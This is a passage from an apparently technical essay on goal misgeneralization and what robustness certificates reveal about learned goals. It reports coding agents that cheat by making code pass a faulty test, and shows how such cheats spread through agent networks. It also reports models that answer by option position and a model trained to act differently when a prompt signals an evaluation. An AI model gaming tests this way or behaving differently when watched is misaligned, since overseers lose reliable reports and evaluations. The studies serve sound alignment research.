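Language model agents can also learn from partners that are not trying to mislead them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with agents that write code. In the main experiments, each problem included a visible test with a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating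 agent made its code pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

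In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

The label on a cheat mattered because agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Permission is only part of the explanation, since 68% is still high and even a rejected cheat shows agents a method that works. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of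 agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

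One accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates do not measure how often cheating would start in deployed systems.

Changing the label from "accepted" to "rejected" is close to a bounded perturbation. It alters four letters, and the right behaviour is the same under both labels because the instructions always forbid cheating. A guarantee of honest behaviour under either label would be what the designers want. The whole network is harder to describe this way because each agent's code becomes part of its neighbours' input, so if the agents change, the records they have to withstand also change.

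A guarantee that covered every possible record would avoid this difficulty. If each agent cheated with a probability of at most 2%, whatever the record contained, then on average at most 2% of a network would cheat, however the agents influenced each other. Claude's 84 honest trials are weaker evidence. If we treat them as independent, we can be 95% confident that its cheating rate is below 3.5%, but only for records like those in the test.

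It is unclear whether the copied cheating is goal misgeneralization. The agents behaved well alone and could still work honestly, and their behaviour fits a goal of getting code accepted. But if the developers' training rewarded code for passing faulty tests, the feedback was wrong. The agents may also have mistakenly concluded from the labels that their designers no longer wanted the rule to apply.

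### A bound that holds against every opponent

In a game with fixed rules and payoffs, a guarantee can exist even against an opponent who studies the system, and KataGo's failures do not rule this out. Such a guarantee does not require a way to measure the distance between opponents.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Choosing each move a third of the time gives an average of 0 against anyone. This is an *equilibrium* strategy, and 0 is the *value* of the game. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, always playing paper would earn an average of 0.25 per round, but the opponent could switch to scissors and win every round.

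A compromise is to play rock 10 times in 30, paper 13 times and scissors 7 times, in random order. This earns 0.05 per round against the opponent who favours rock. An opponent who always plays rock loses to this strategy on average, while one who always plays paper or always plays scissors wins 0.10 per round. An opponent can't do better by mixing the three moves, so the strategy never loses more than 0.10 per round on average, even to an opponent who knows it.

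Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, apply this idea to small games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. They consider games with two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For a strategy σ, they calculate

B(σ) = (the most that any opponent can win against σ) − (the value of the game to the opponent).

The agent's expected result is then at least its value of the game minus B(σ), because the opponent cannot win more than the calculated maximum. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and records how often the opponent takes each action. Once the record shows with enough confidence that the opponent departs from equilibrium, the agent computes a strategy to exploit the departure. It calculates B for the complete new strategy and plays that strategy only if B is within a chosen limit. If its model of the opponent is wrong, the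 agent may win less than it could have, but the bound still holds.

The main test used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Against 24 scripted opponents, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent ended up earning about 0.21 chips per hand more than the equilibrium guarantees. A cautious alternative that waits for proof of profit earned 0.03. Another method randomly alternated between playing the equilibrium strategy and fully exploiting the opponent's apparent weaknesses. It earned 0.23, but a well-prepared opponent could have won 2.04 chips per hand from it, over 13 times the limit.

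Li and Huang then audited the agent against three opponents that change their behaviour. One computes the most damaging reply whenever the agent changes strategy. Another deliberately makes mistakes, then punishes the agent for exploiting them. The last plays the equilibrium for 400 hands before it deviates. For every hand, the researchers calculated the agent's expected result exactly and checked that it was no worse than −B, with a tolerance of 0.005.

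All 36,000 hands passed, 12,000 in each of three games. In Leduc, the worst expected loss was 0.0633 chips, the same as the bound for that hand. Without a limit on B, the agent lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand to the opponent that always computes the most damaging reply. The bound is proven, so the audit mainly checks that the software applies it correctly. This check is stricter in some games than in others. In Liar's Dice, the largest B for any strategy the agent played was 0.003, which is smaller than the tolerance, so an expected loss of more than twice the bound would have passed.

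The guarantee concerns expected results, so an unlucky agent can still lose much more over a few hands. It also depends on the rules and payoffs, so the agent has to recalculate B if the game later allows larger bets, just as it would need a new certificate after gaining a new tool. The calculation also relies on the players having opposite interests. Gleave and colleagues restricted their attacks to such games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. For example, a pedestrian who repeatedly steps into the road can hold up any car designed not to hit people.

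The other main limit is the size of the game. Calculating B for one strategy took about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, because the computer could go through the whole game. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and Wang and colleagues describe the exact calculation as infeasible. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) presents a faster program for finding the result of perfect play. Its examples include a 4 by 7 board, which has 28 points, compared with 361 on the board where KataGo lost.

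## What a certificate shows about the learned goal

A proven bound on a poker agent's losses holds whatever its opponent does, because the rules define a loss. For most trained agents, developers also need to know whether the agent is pursuing the goal they intended. A certificate can be evidence for or against this, depending on which changes it covers.

### From a certificate to a goal

The earlier examples showed that correct training feedback can fit more than one goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that when it does, a training method that isn't biased toward any particular fully capable agent may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training.

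Evidence can distinguish two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this to tests of language models. If two hypotheses about a model's alignment give the same probability to every result a test can produce, no rule based on those results can distinguish them.

Passing a certificate is one such result. A given network either passes or fails, so the probability of passing reflects the developer's uncertainty about which network training has produced. For a given goal, this probability is the share of networks pursuing that goal that would pass.

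A competent agent should usually pass certification for invariance if its goal recommends the same action throughout the perturbation set, and should fail if its goal requires it to change its action somewhere in the set. The certificate therefore helps to distinguish an intended goal from a proxy only if exactly one of them recommends a change of action within the set.

### Four kinds of perturbation set

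Suppose a mouse has been trained in a maze with a fork, where a lamp always stood beside the cheese and both were usually in the left arm. The designers want the mouse to go to the cheese, but it may have learned to go to the lamp, or just to turn left, which usually worked. A developer might assign a probability of 45% to the mouse having learned to go to the cheese, 45% to the lamp and 10% to turning left.

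The developer takes a picture with the cheese and the lamp on the left and tries to certify that the mouse turns left for every picture in a set of altered versions. We assume that a mouse passes with probability 0.8 if turning left serves its goal in every picture. It can still fail because it makes a mistake or the certification method is too conservative. If turning right would serve its goal better in at least one picture, we assume that it passes with probability 0.05, since it may overlook the change. A mouse with a habit of turning left passes with probability 0.8 for every set.

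Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after a pass:

P(goal | pass) = P(goal) × P(pass | goal) / P(pass),

where P(pass) is the sum of P(goal) × P(pass | goal) over the three explanations.

| What varies in the set | Cheese goal's recommendation | Lamp goal's recommendation | Cheese goal after a pass | Lamp goal after a pass | Habit after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the walls | same | same | 45% | 45% | 10% |
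| Position of the lamp | same | changes | 78% | 5% | 17% |
| Position of the cheese | changes | same | 5% | 78% | 17% |
| Position of both, together | changes | changes | 18% | 18% | 64% |

When only the wall colour varies, the three products are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives back the original probabilities, so the pass is no evidence about the goal, and more certificates of this kind would not add any.

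When the lamp moves and the cheese stays, the product for the lamp goal falls to 0.0225. The sum is now 0.4625, so the probability of the cheese goal rises to 0.36/0.4625, or 78%, which is 16 times the probability of the lamp goal.

When the cheese moves and the lamp stays, the lamp goal is 16 times as probable as the cheese goal by the same calculation. This happens in CoinRun, where an agent that ignores the coin is perfectly stable when the coin moves.

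If the mouse still turns left when both objects move together, it is probably following neither. The products are 0.0225, 0.0225 and 0.08, so the probability of the habit rises from 10% to 64%.

These results depend on how competent we assume the mouse is. If it often overlooked objects, raising the 0.05 to 0.4, a pass with a moving lamp would favour the cheese goal by only 2 to 1.

A failed certificate is also evidence. When the lamp moves, a mouse that wants the cheese fails certification with probability 0.2 and one that follows the lamp fails with probability 0.95, so a failure favours the lamp goal by almost 5 to 1. When the cheese moves, a failure favours the cheese goal by the same ratio. But many certification methods are more conservative. If a method certified only an eighth as many mice of each kind, a pass with a moving lamp would still favour the cheese goal by 16 to 1, but a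 failure would favour the lamp goal by only about 1.1 to 1.

A norm ball rarely isolates the informative change. Suppose moving the lamp changes the picture by 3 in ℓ2 norm and moving the cheese changes it by 6. A budget of 1, which is typical of the certificates described earlier, includes neither move, so a pass is no evidence about the goal. A budget of 4 includes only the lamp's move, so a pass favours the cheese goal. A budget of 7 includes both moves, separately and together, so a pass counts against both goals. If the cheese were the fainter object, a budget of 4 could include only the cheese's move, and a pass would favour the lamp goal. A developer who wants evidence for the intended goal therefore has to choose the set of perturbations by which objects move, not by how much the pixels change.

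### Certificates of reward

Because the reward reflects the intended goal, passing a certificate of reward favours that goal if the certificate covers mazes in which the cheese really moves. A mouse that wants the cheese can earn the reward in all of these mazes, while one that follows the lamp earns nothing when the lamp and the cheese are apart.

Certificates against perturbed observations work differently, because the attacker changes only what the agent sees. Suppose the cheese stays in the left arm but the attacker makes it appear on the right. A mouse that wants the cheese turns right and earns nothing, while one that follows the lamp turns left and collects the cheese, so a high certified reward against this attacker is evidence for the lamp goal. If the attacker can move only the image of the lamp, a high certified reward is evidence for the cheese goal. If the attacker can change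 only the wall colour, both mice earn as much as in training.

What a certificate shows about the learned goal also depends on the level of reward it guarantees. If the cheese and the lamp are apart in 2% of mazes, a mouse that follows the lamp can still earn 98% of the available reward on average, so a guarantee of 90% on average would not exclude it. A guarantee of 90% in every maze would exclude it. So would a tight limit on the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible reward, which minimax regret training tries to reduce.

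### A model that learned to choose option A

In two studies from 2026, language models learned rules that a well-chosen certificate of invariance could have detected. In both, following the learned rule requires changing behavior within a natural perturbation set, while following the intended goal does not.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into four-option questions. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of these questions, with the correct answer always at option A. The reward was always correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. For comparison, they trained other copies with the options in random positions, then tested all the models on 135 new questions with randomly placed answers.

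Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on about 99% of the test questions and got about 26% right, while the copy trained on random positions chose A on 33% and got 67% right. The larger Qwen2.5 models largely kept their accuracy when trained with the ambiguous reward. The same reward therefore led different models to learn different rules, and a developer could not have told from the training reward which rule a model had learned.

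Some of the models that chose A could still do the maths. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was answer D, but chose A. According to a judge model, its reasoning supported the correct answer while its choice was wrong on 66% of the test questions, compared with 6% for the copy trained on random positions. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19% and zero. The size of the effect differs between the two measures, but both indicate that the model kept an ability it did not use when choosing, so its wrong choices were not simply a capability failure.

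The four options of a multiple-choice question have 24 possible orders, so a developer can check all of them without choosing a distance. A pass can be evidence that the model learned to solve the problem or that it learned to choose A, depending on which output has to stay the same. If the letter has to stay the same, a model that always chooses A passes, and one that solves the problem fails because the correct letter changes. If the content of the chosen answer has to stay the same, the model that solves the problem passes, and the one that always chooses A fails because each answer is in position A in six of the 24 orders.

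A certificate for the content would have caught the models that always chose A, but a failure on one question would not prove that a model learned this rule. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes earlier findings that ordinary language models also prefer options in certain positions, and that how often their answers flip is related to their accuracy and uncertainty. A developer would need to check whether the choices consistently follow one letter, or compare the model with a copy trained on random positions.

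Engineers can also build this property into a model. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) proves that, in its design, reordering the options reorders the output probabilities in the same way, up to rounding errors. *Set-LLM* (2025) removes order bias through the architecture of a language model. *IJev* (2026) averages over reordered prompts. Its proof assumes a deterministic model, so a model whose outputs vary randomly can still change its answer. Every network with such a design passes regardless of what it has learned, so a pass is no longer evidence about training. These designs are still useful because they prevent the model from choosing by position.

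A certificate can help rule out one proxy for the intended goal, but it leaves others in place, such as choosing the longest option. Suppose there is a 50% probability that the model learned the intended goal and a 5% probability for each of ten proxies. Completely ruling out one proxy raises the probability of the intended goal only to about 53%.

Invariance to order is also wrong for some questions. *RoToR* (2025) notes that tasks in which order seems irrelevant can include inputs where it matters. If one option reads "both of the above", moving it changes its meaning and perhaps the right answer.

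Mishra and colleagues also tried reordering the options in a moral question, which were to earn money by killing people or through honest work. The Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained on A chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, but in none of 50 samples when it was option B. If they had tested only the first order, the model would have seemed to prefer violence, and a certificate that typing errors did not change its choice would have strengthened that impression. The test used only one question, but the swap clearly distinguishes a preference for a position from a preference for what the option describes.

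### A model that answered under one tag

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a generalization failure. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each of a set of multiple-choice science questions, then trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on examples of two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, while Bob does the reverse. After training, the model responded as each character about half the time.

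The researchers next trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions with tag A, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy under tag A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Under tag B it fell from 0.40 to 0, because the model now almost always responded as Alice. Training on tag B had the opposite effect.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let wᵢ be the probability that the model responds as character i, and rᵢ that character's average reward in training. The overall average is R = Σ wᵢrᵢ. If the model sets the probabilities through adjustable scores ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(ηᵢ), then raising ηᵢ slightly changes R at the rate

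wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under tag A, Bob earns 0, and each has a probability of 0.5. Then R is 0.3 and the rates are 0.15 for Alice and −0.15 for Bob, so training makes Alice more likely. The calculation doesn't depend on what Alice does under tag B.

The two tags differ by one letter, and the right answer is the same under both. An attempt to certify that the model gives the same answer under either tag would have failed on almost any question the model answered under tag A. A bounded perturbation is enough to reveal the problem here because the learned rule depends on a one-letter difference that is irrelevant to the intended goal.

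The researchers had taught the model to refuse, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces such a rule. A refusal is also weak evidence of a competing goal. A variant comes closer to the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal, because the model learned to give the letter after the correct one under the other tag, which it can do reliably only by working out the correct answer.

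For a language model, the certificate would probably be statistical. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that proofs based on a network's internal calculations do not scale to modern language models. Its programming language, also called Lumos, lets developers certify a model over a declared distribution of prompts, much as LLMCert-T does for tools. The prompts can include pairs that differ in one attribute. A developer could draw 300 questions and ask each under both tags. If the answers match in all 300 pairs, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of pairs from the same distribution would match. However, a model that reacted to the tag on only one question in 500 would pass this test about 55% of the time.

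Sampling is also reliable only if the model behaves the same way on test prompts as it will in use. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama 3.2 3B to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when equivalent prompts lacked the signal. A proof for every prompt in a set would avoid this problem within the set, because it would also cover the prompts without the signal.

### Do certified models learn better features?

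Even a certificate over harmless changes might be indirect evidence for the intended goal. A model that relies on faint textures will fail when small perturbations destroy them, so training for robustness might lead it to use the features people use. In the maze, mice that want the cheese would then pass the test with different wall colours more often than mice that follow the lamp.

Some evidence supports this view. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) cite findings that robust models have gradients that match human perception better and features that transfer better to new tasks. But in their own experiments, robust training often made image classifiers rely more on the background, a cue that accompanies the object but doesn't define it.

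One test measured how much accuracy models lost when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class. It included 20 models trained to resist attacks, ten with an ℓ2 limit on the attacks and ten with an ℓ∞ limit. Nine of the ℓ2 models and five of the ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than ordinary models did. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

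The robust models also did worse on photographs of household objects in unusual settings than expected from their lower accuracy on standard photographs. They showed no such extra loss under noise and blur, which don't change the relation between objects and backgrounds.

A linear model helps to explain this. It predicts y as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ is the core feature and x₂ is the background. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change the prediction by at most

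ε√(θ₁² + θ₂²).

Suppose the core feature x₁ and the background feature x₂ both equal y in training. With weights of 1 and 0, the model uses only the core feature, and an attacker can change the prediction by up to ε. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, its training predictions are the same, but the attacker can change them by at most 0.71ε. Robust training therefore favors the model that also uses the background.

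For an ℓ∞ budget, the limit is ε(|θ₁| + |θ₂|), which is ε for both models. The background then gives an advantage only if its values are larger than the core feature's, as in Tramèr and colleagues' artificial task.

The effect does not always go in this direction. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) trained linear classifiers on artificial data with one core and one spurious feature. ℓ∞ perturbations could reduce reliance on the spurious feature when that feature was only moderately correlated with the label, or when the core feature was easier to learn. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could increase reliance on it.

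These studies concern models trained against attacks, which may not have certificates. Still, they show that robustness to small changes can favour either feature. A developer would need to know how strong each feature is and how easy it is to learn before treating a certificate over harmless changes as evidence that the model learned the intended goal.

### Is stability at least necessary?

A mouse that wants the cheese should not change direction because of a speck of dust. An agent must therefore be stable under harmless changes to pursue its goal reliably, and a certificate can rule out agents that are not. But competent agents with either goal can have this stability, so a certificate does not show which goal an agent has learned.

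Suppose a developer assigns a 40% probability to the mouse wanting the cheese, 40% to it following the lamp, and 20% to it being erratic. If a mouse with either goal has an 80% chance of passing a noise certificate and an erratic mouse has a 10% chance, a pass changes these probabilities to 48%, 48% and 3%. The pass makes both the intended goal and skilful pursuit of the wrong goal more probable, because most erratic mice fail.

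A certificate helps show that an agent meets the "robust capabilities" half of the definition of goal misgeneralization. A certificate of reward is direct evidence of capability within its perturbation set, but a certificate of invariance must be combined with evidence of good performance.

Even the evidence about capability may not extend beyond the set. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) reports that Atari agents trained with methods that certify robustness were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several natural changes in the picture. In Pong, shifting the picture by two pixels along one axis and one along the other was enough to make an agent lose 21–0. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that certified training limits how well agents generalize.

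A certified failure also doesn't show why the model failed. Chaudhary and colleagues found with high confidence that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time when an autonomous car had to turn right in the rain. The model may have misread the scenes, or recognized the hazards but given them too little weight.

Stability is also needed only where the right answer stays the same. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. They labelled a pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if the response should take the difference into account, and "agnostic" if either would be acceptable. A pair of prompts about prostate cancer, for example, may be dependent because a man and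 a woman may need different answers. A certificate that covered the dependent pairs would reward a model for ignoring relevant information.

Their experiments also show that a model can be stable without being useful. They first trained a model on conversations that did not mention people, and it responded consistently to the paired prompts but was unhelpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but less consistent, partly because the reward model's scores varied with race and gender. A developer who looked only at a certificate of consistency would have preferred the unhelpful version.

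One training method kept a model's answers consistent on multiple-choice tests but did considerably worse when the model wrote free text. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels involve contestable judgements about when a difference should matter, and anyone who certifies invariance has to make the same judgements.

### Can developers widen the perturbation set?

If a certificate over noise gives no evidence about the goal, a developer can widen the certified set to include cases that distinguish the goals, such as new option orders, tags or lamp positions. This is the best of the replies, and both 2026 studies support it. But a wider set helps only if the certified property still matches the intended goal. Once the cheese can move, the developer has to certify that the mouse goes to the cheese, not that it keeps turning left.

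The developer also has to know which cases to add. Barzdukas and colleagues built a version with six tags, A to F, and 20 characters, each of which answered under a different set of three tags. After reinforcement learning on A, D and F, the model was about 60% accurate under those tags and 0% accurate under the other three. A developer who widened the certificate from tag A to tags A, D and F would have found the same behaviour under all three, but the model would still refuse under B, C and E.

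Adding new cases as they appear may not be enough either. In another version, the tags were years from 2024 to 2027. The model learned from three characters, who answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first it mostly followed the character with the 2024 cutoff. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 raised the probability of the 2025 cutoff to 81%, although the character with the 2026 cutoff would have earned the same reward. This follows from the formula for wᵢ, because when two characters earn equal rewards, the one that starts with the higher probability gains faster. Further training on questions from 2026 raised the probability of the 2026 cutoff to 96%.

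Accuracy on 2027 stayed at 0 throughout. After each round, a certificate for all the years used so far could have passed, and the model would still have failed on the next year. This result was also built into the experiment, because none of the three characters ever answered a question from 2027. A developer could add the 2027 tag in advance here, since a tag is only text, but real questions from a future year may contain events and products that nobody can yet put into a test.

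Some distinguishing cases are not edits of one another. Barzdukas and colleagues also replaced the tags with two kinds of task, reading comprehension and science questions. Training on either again reduced accuracy on the other to 0. A science question is not an altered version of a reading passage, so there are no natural pairs on which to certify invariance. The developer would have to measure whether the model answers correctly on each task.

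## Tests and guarantees that bear on goals

A developer can also describe a shift without comparing individual inputs, by asking how often training and use include cases where two goals call for different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues base a formal model of goal misgeneralization on this idea. They prove that ordinary training permits it when such cases are rare, and that a different training objective rules it out within a specified set of environments.

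### When distinguishing cases become common

In the model, a policy's *regret* in a maze is the best possible return in that maze minus the policy's own return. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A maze is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal has regret above C under the intended goal, where C is a constant such as 0.8. In an ordinary maze, every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the intended one. A *proxy-distinguishing shift* raises the share of distinguishing mazes from α in training to β in deployment.

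Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 0.1% of training mazes and 100% of deployment mazes, so α = 0.001 and β = 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret in the other 99.9% of training mazes, so its average regret in training is at most 0.001. Its average regret in deployment can be more than 0.8.

Theorem 1 generalizes this example. The optimization error ε is how far training may fall short of the highest possible average return. If α is at most ε, training would accept some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal in deployment but has an average regret there of more than βC. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every maze. It loses no return in ordinary mazes, and losing all of it in the distinguishing mazes would lower its training average by at most α, which is within the permitted error ε. The theorem shows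 only that training could end with such a policy.

### Bounding the change in frequency

This shift can be bounded, although not by a ball around an input. Let D be a policy's average regret in distinguishing mazes and N its average regret in ordinary ones. Then

training regret = αD + (1 − α)N,

deployment regret = βD + (1 − β)N.

If D and N are the same in training and deployment, each term in the second line equals the term above it multiplied by β/α or (1 − β)/(1 − α). Therefore

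deployment regret ≤ max(β/α, (1 − β)/(1 − α)) × training regret.

Since β is larger than α, the larger factor is β/α. If the share of distinguishing mazes rises from 10% to 50%, the factor is 5, so with a training regret of 0.01, deployment regret is at most 0.05. For the mouse with α = 0.001 and β = 1, the factor is 1,000. A training regret of 0.001 gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. If α = 0, no bound exists, because the training regret does not depend on D.

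*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of limit in a different setting. No set of situations may be more than k times as probable as it is under a fixed baseline distribution. If the training mazes are the baseline, k is 1,000 for the mouse's shift.

When the factor is large, training regret must be very low. To guarantee that the mouse's deployment regret is at most 0.05, the developer would have to reduce its training regret to 0.00005. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 random training mazes without a failure. If the developer could recognize distinguishing mazes, 59 of them without a failure would be enough.

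The bound also assumes that the distinguishing mazes in training resemble those in deployment. If training only moves the cheese a few steps from the corner, D may be small in training and large in deployment. This is a realistic concern, since Langosco and colleagues' mice kept relying on location after training with cheese near the corner.

### Training against the worst-case regret

The alternative objective lets an adversary choose the mazes. For each policy π, the adversary picks the distribution Λ over the declared mazes that gives the highest average regret G, and training looks for the policy that does best against this choice:

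min over π of [max over Λ of G(π, Λ)].

Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of this minimum earns a return within ε of the highest possible in deployment, whatever α and β are. The argument has three steps:

1. The deployment mazes come from the declared set, so the policy's regret there cannot exceed its regret under the worst distribution.
2. Training has brought that worst-case regret to within ε of the lowest achievable value.
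3. The lowest achievable value is 0, because the policy observes the whole maze, and so a single policy can act optimally in each one.

The mouse that always goes to the corner fails this standard because the adversary would select mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret can exceed 0.8. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return under every distribution of the declared mazes must be within ε of the minimum. If the adversary misses the highest regret by up to 0.1, the guarantee weakens by 0.1.

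The adversary maximizes regret. An adversary that minimized return, as in a robust Markov decision process, would favour mazes where walls cut off the cheese, because these give the lowest returns, but agents can learn nothing from them. When the researchers trained agents against such an adversary in the corner task, in most runs about 80% of the mazes in its collection were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents then did badly even in ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has a regret of 0, so an adversary that measures regret correctly does not favour it.

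### The maze experiments

Real training only approximates either objective, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared methods on three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and reaching the dish is the proxy goal. The third has three keys and ten chests in ordinary mazes, and ten keys and three chests in distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

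*Domain randomization*, the standard method, draws new mazes at random from a fixed mixture. The regret-based methods train the agent on a collection of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret. *Prioritized level replay* finds these mazes by random sampling. *ACCEL* also makes small edits to mazes already in the collection, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could copy a distinguishing maze but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

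Domain randomization produced goal misgeneralization in the corner task and the keys task until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent it. For comparison, 2% greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero when a program calculated the exact best possible return in each maze.

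The failures met the usual criteria for goal misgeneralization. The agents still did well in ordinary mazes, and they scored highly on the proxy goal in mazes that distinguished it from the intended one.

Longer training helped domain randomization a little. In the dish task, at a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Each regret-based run took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because estimating regret also required playing through candidate mazes.

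The thresholds also depend on how easy the proxy is to learn. In the main experiments with the dish, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When each position was encoded once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares.

The regret-based methods failed in several ways, including when the training mixture contained no distinguishing mazes for the adversary to select. ACCEL overcame this when the researchers allowed its edits to move the cheese anywhere or to change the numbers of keys and chests, but this solution works only if developers include the relevant change among the permitted edits.

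Poor estimates of regret caused another failure. When the best possible return isn't known, a program has to estimate it, for example from the highest return the agent has ever earned in that maze. Suppose the best policy would earn 3 and the agent has always earned 1. The estimated regret is then 0 instead of 2, so the maze drops out of the collection. ACCEL with this kind of estimate did worse than domain randomization in the keys task, where agents seldom earn high returns by chance in distinguishing mazes.

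The researchers also tested policies in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some policies that did well overall still failed to collect the cheese in certain positions. Theorem 2 is about an ideal objective, so it doesn't certify any particular trained policy. To apply it to one, a developer would have to know the policy's true worst-case regret over the declared set. Exhaustive testing can determine this for 122 cheese positions, but not for every arrangement of walls in a 13-by-13 maze.

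### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 requires no distance between mazes, and it allows the right action to change from one maze to the next. It can therefore cover several shifts that a certificate of invariance cannot, including a moved coin, surplus keys, a slippery floor and longer episodes. It can also cover a partner that visits spheres in the wrong order. In each case, the developer has to include the variation in the declared set before training.

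The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing cases. If a programmer rewards a warehouse robot for taking every red-tagged box to the returns desk, worst-case training will teach it to do that, and it will fail when red comes to mean "urgent". Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these rare situations, because designers have thought less about them.

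Adding both meanings of the tag to the declared set doesn't help if the robot cannot tell which one applies. Step 3 of the proof then fails, because no policy is right under both meanings. If a correct delivery earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the robot's regret is at least 0.5 under one of the meanings, whatever it does with a red tag. This also weakens the guarantee for boxes with clear written labels. A policy can have a regret of 0.5 on those boxes and still achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret, because that value is already 0.5. The researchers point to a refinement of the objective that addresses this weakness for the clear cases, but the robot still can't determine what the red tag means.

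The set of actions is also fixed. An assistant that gains a refund tool can follow policies that the original problem did not include, so the developer has to define a new problem and train again.

A declared set can only partly cover other agents. A developer can include a list of opponents in the set, but the agent may not know which one it faces. In one round of rock-paper-scissors against an unknown opponent who always plays the same move, the best reply would earn 1, but no strategy can guarantee more than an average of 0, so the worst-case regret is at least 1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the guarantee for such settings is only an average of about 0, although playing paper would win every time. The guarantee does not cover an opponent who finds a strategy outside the list, as the attackers of KataGo did.

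Background changes that nobody thought to declare, such as the pandemic in the scheduling example, are outside it too.

### Predicting a goal from training history

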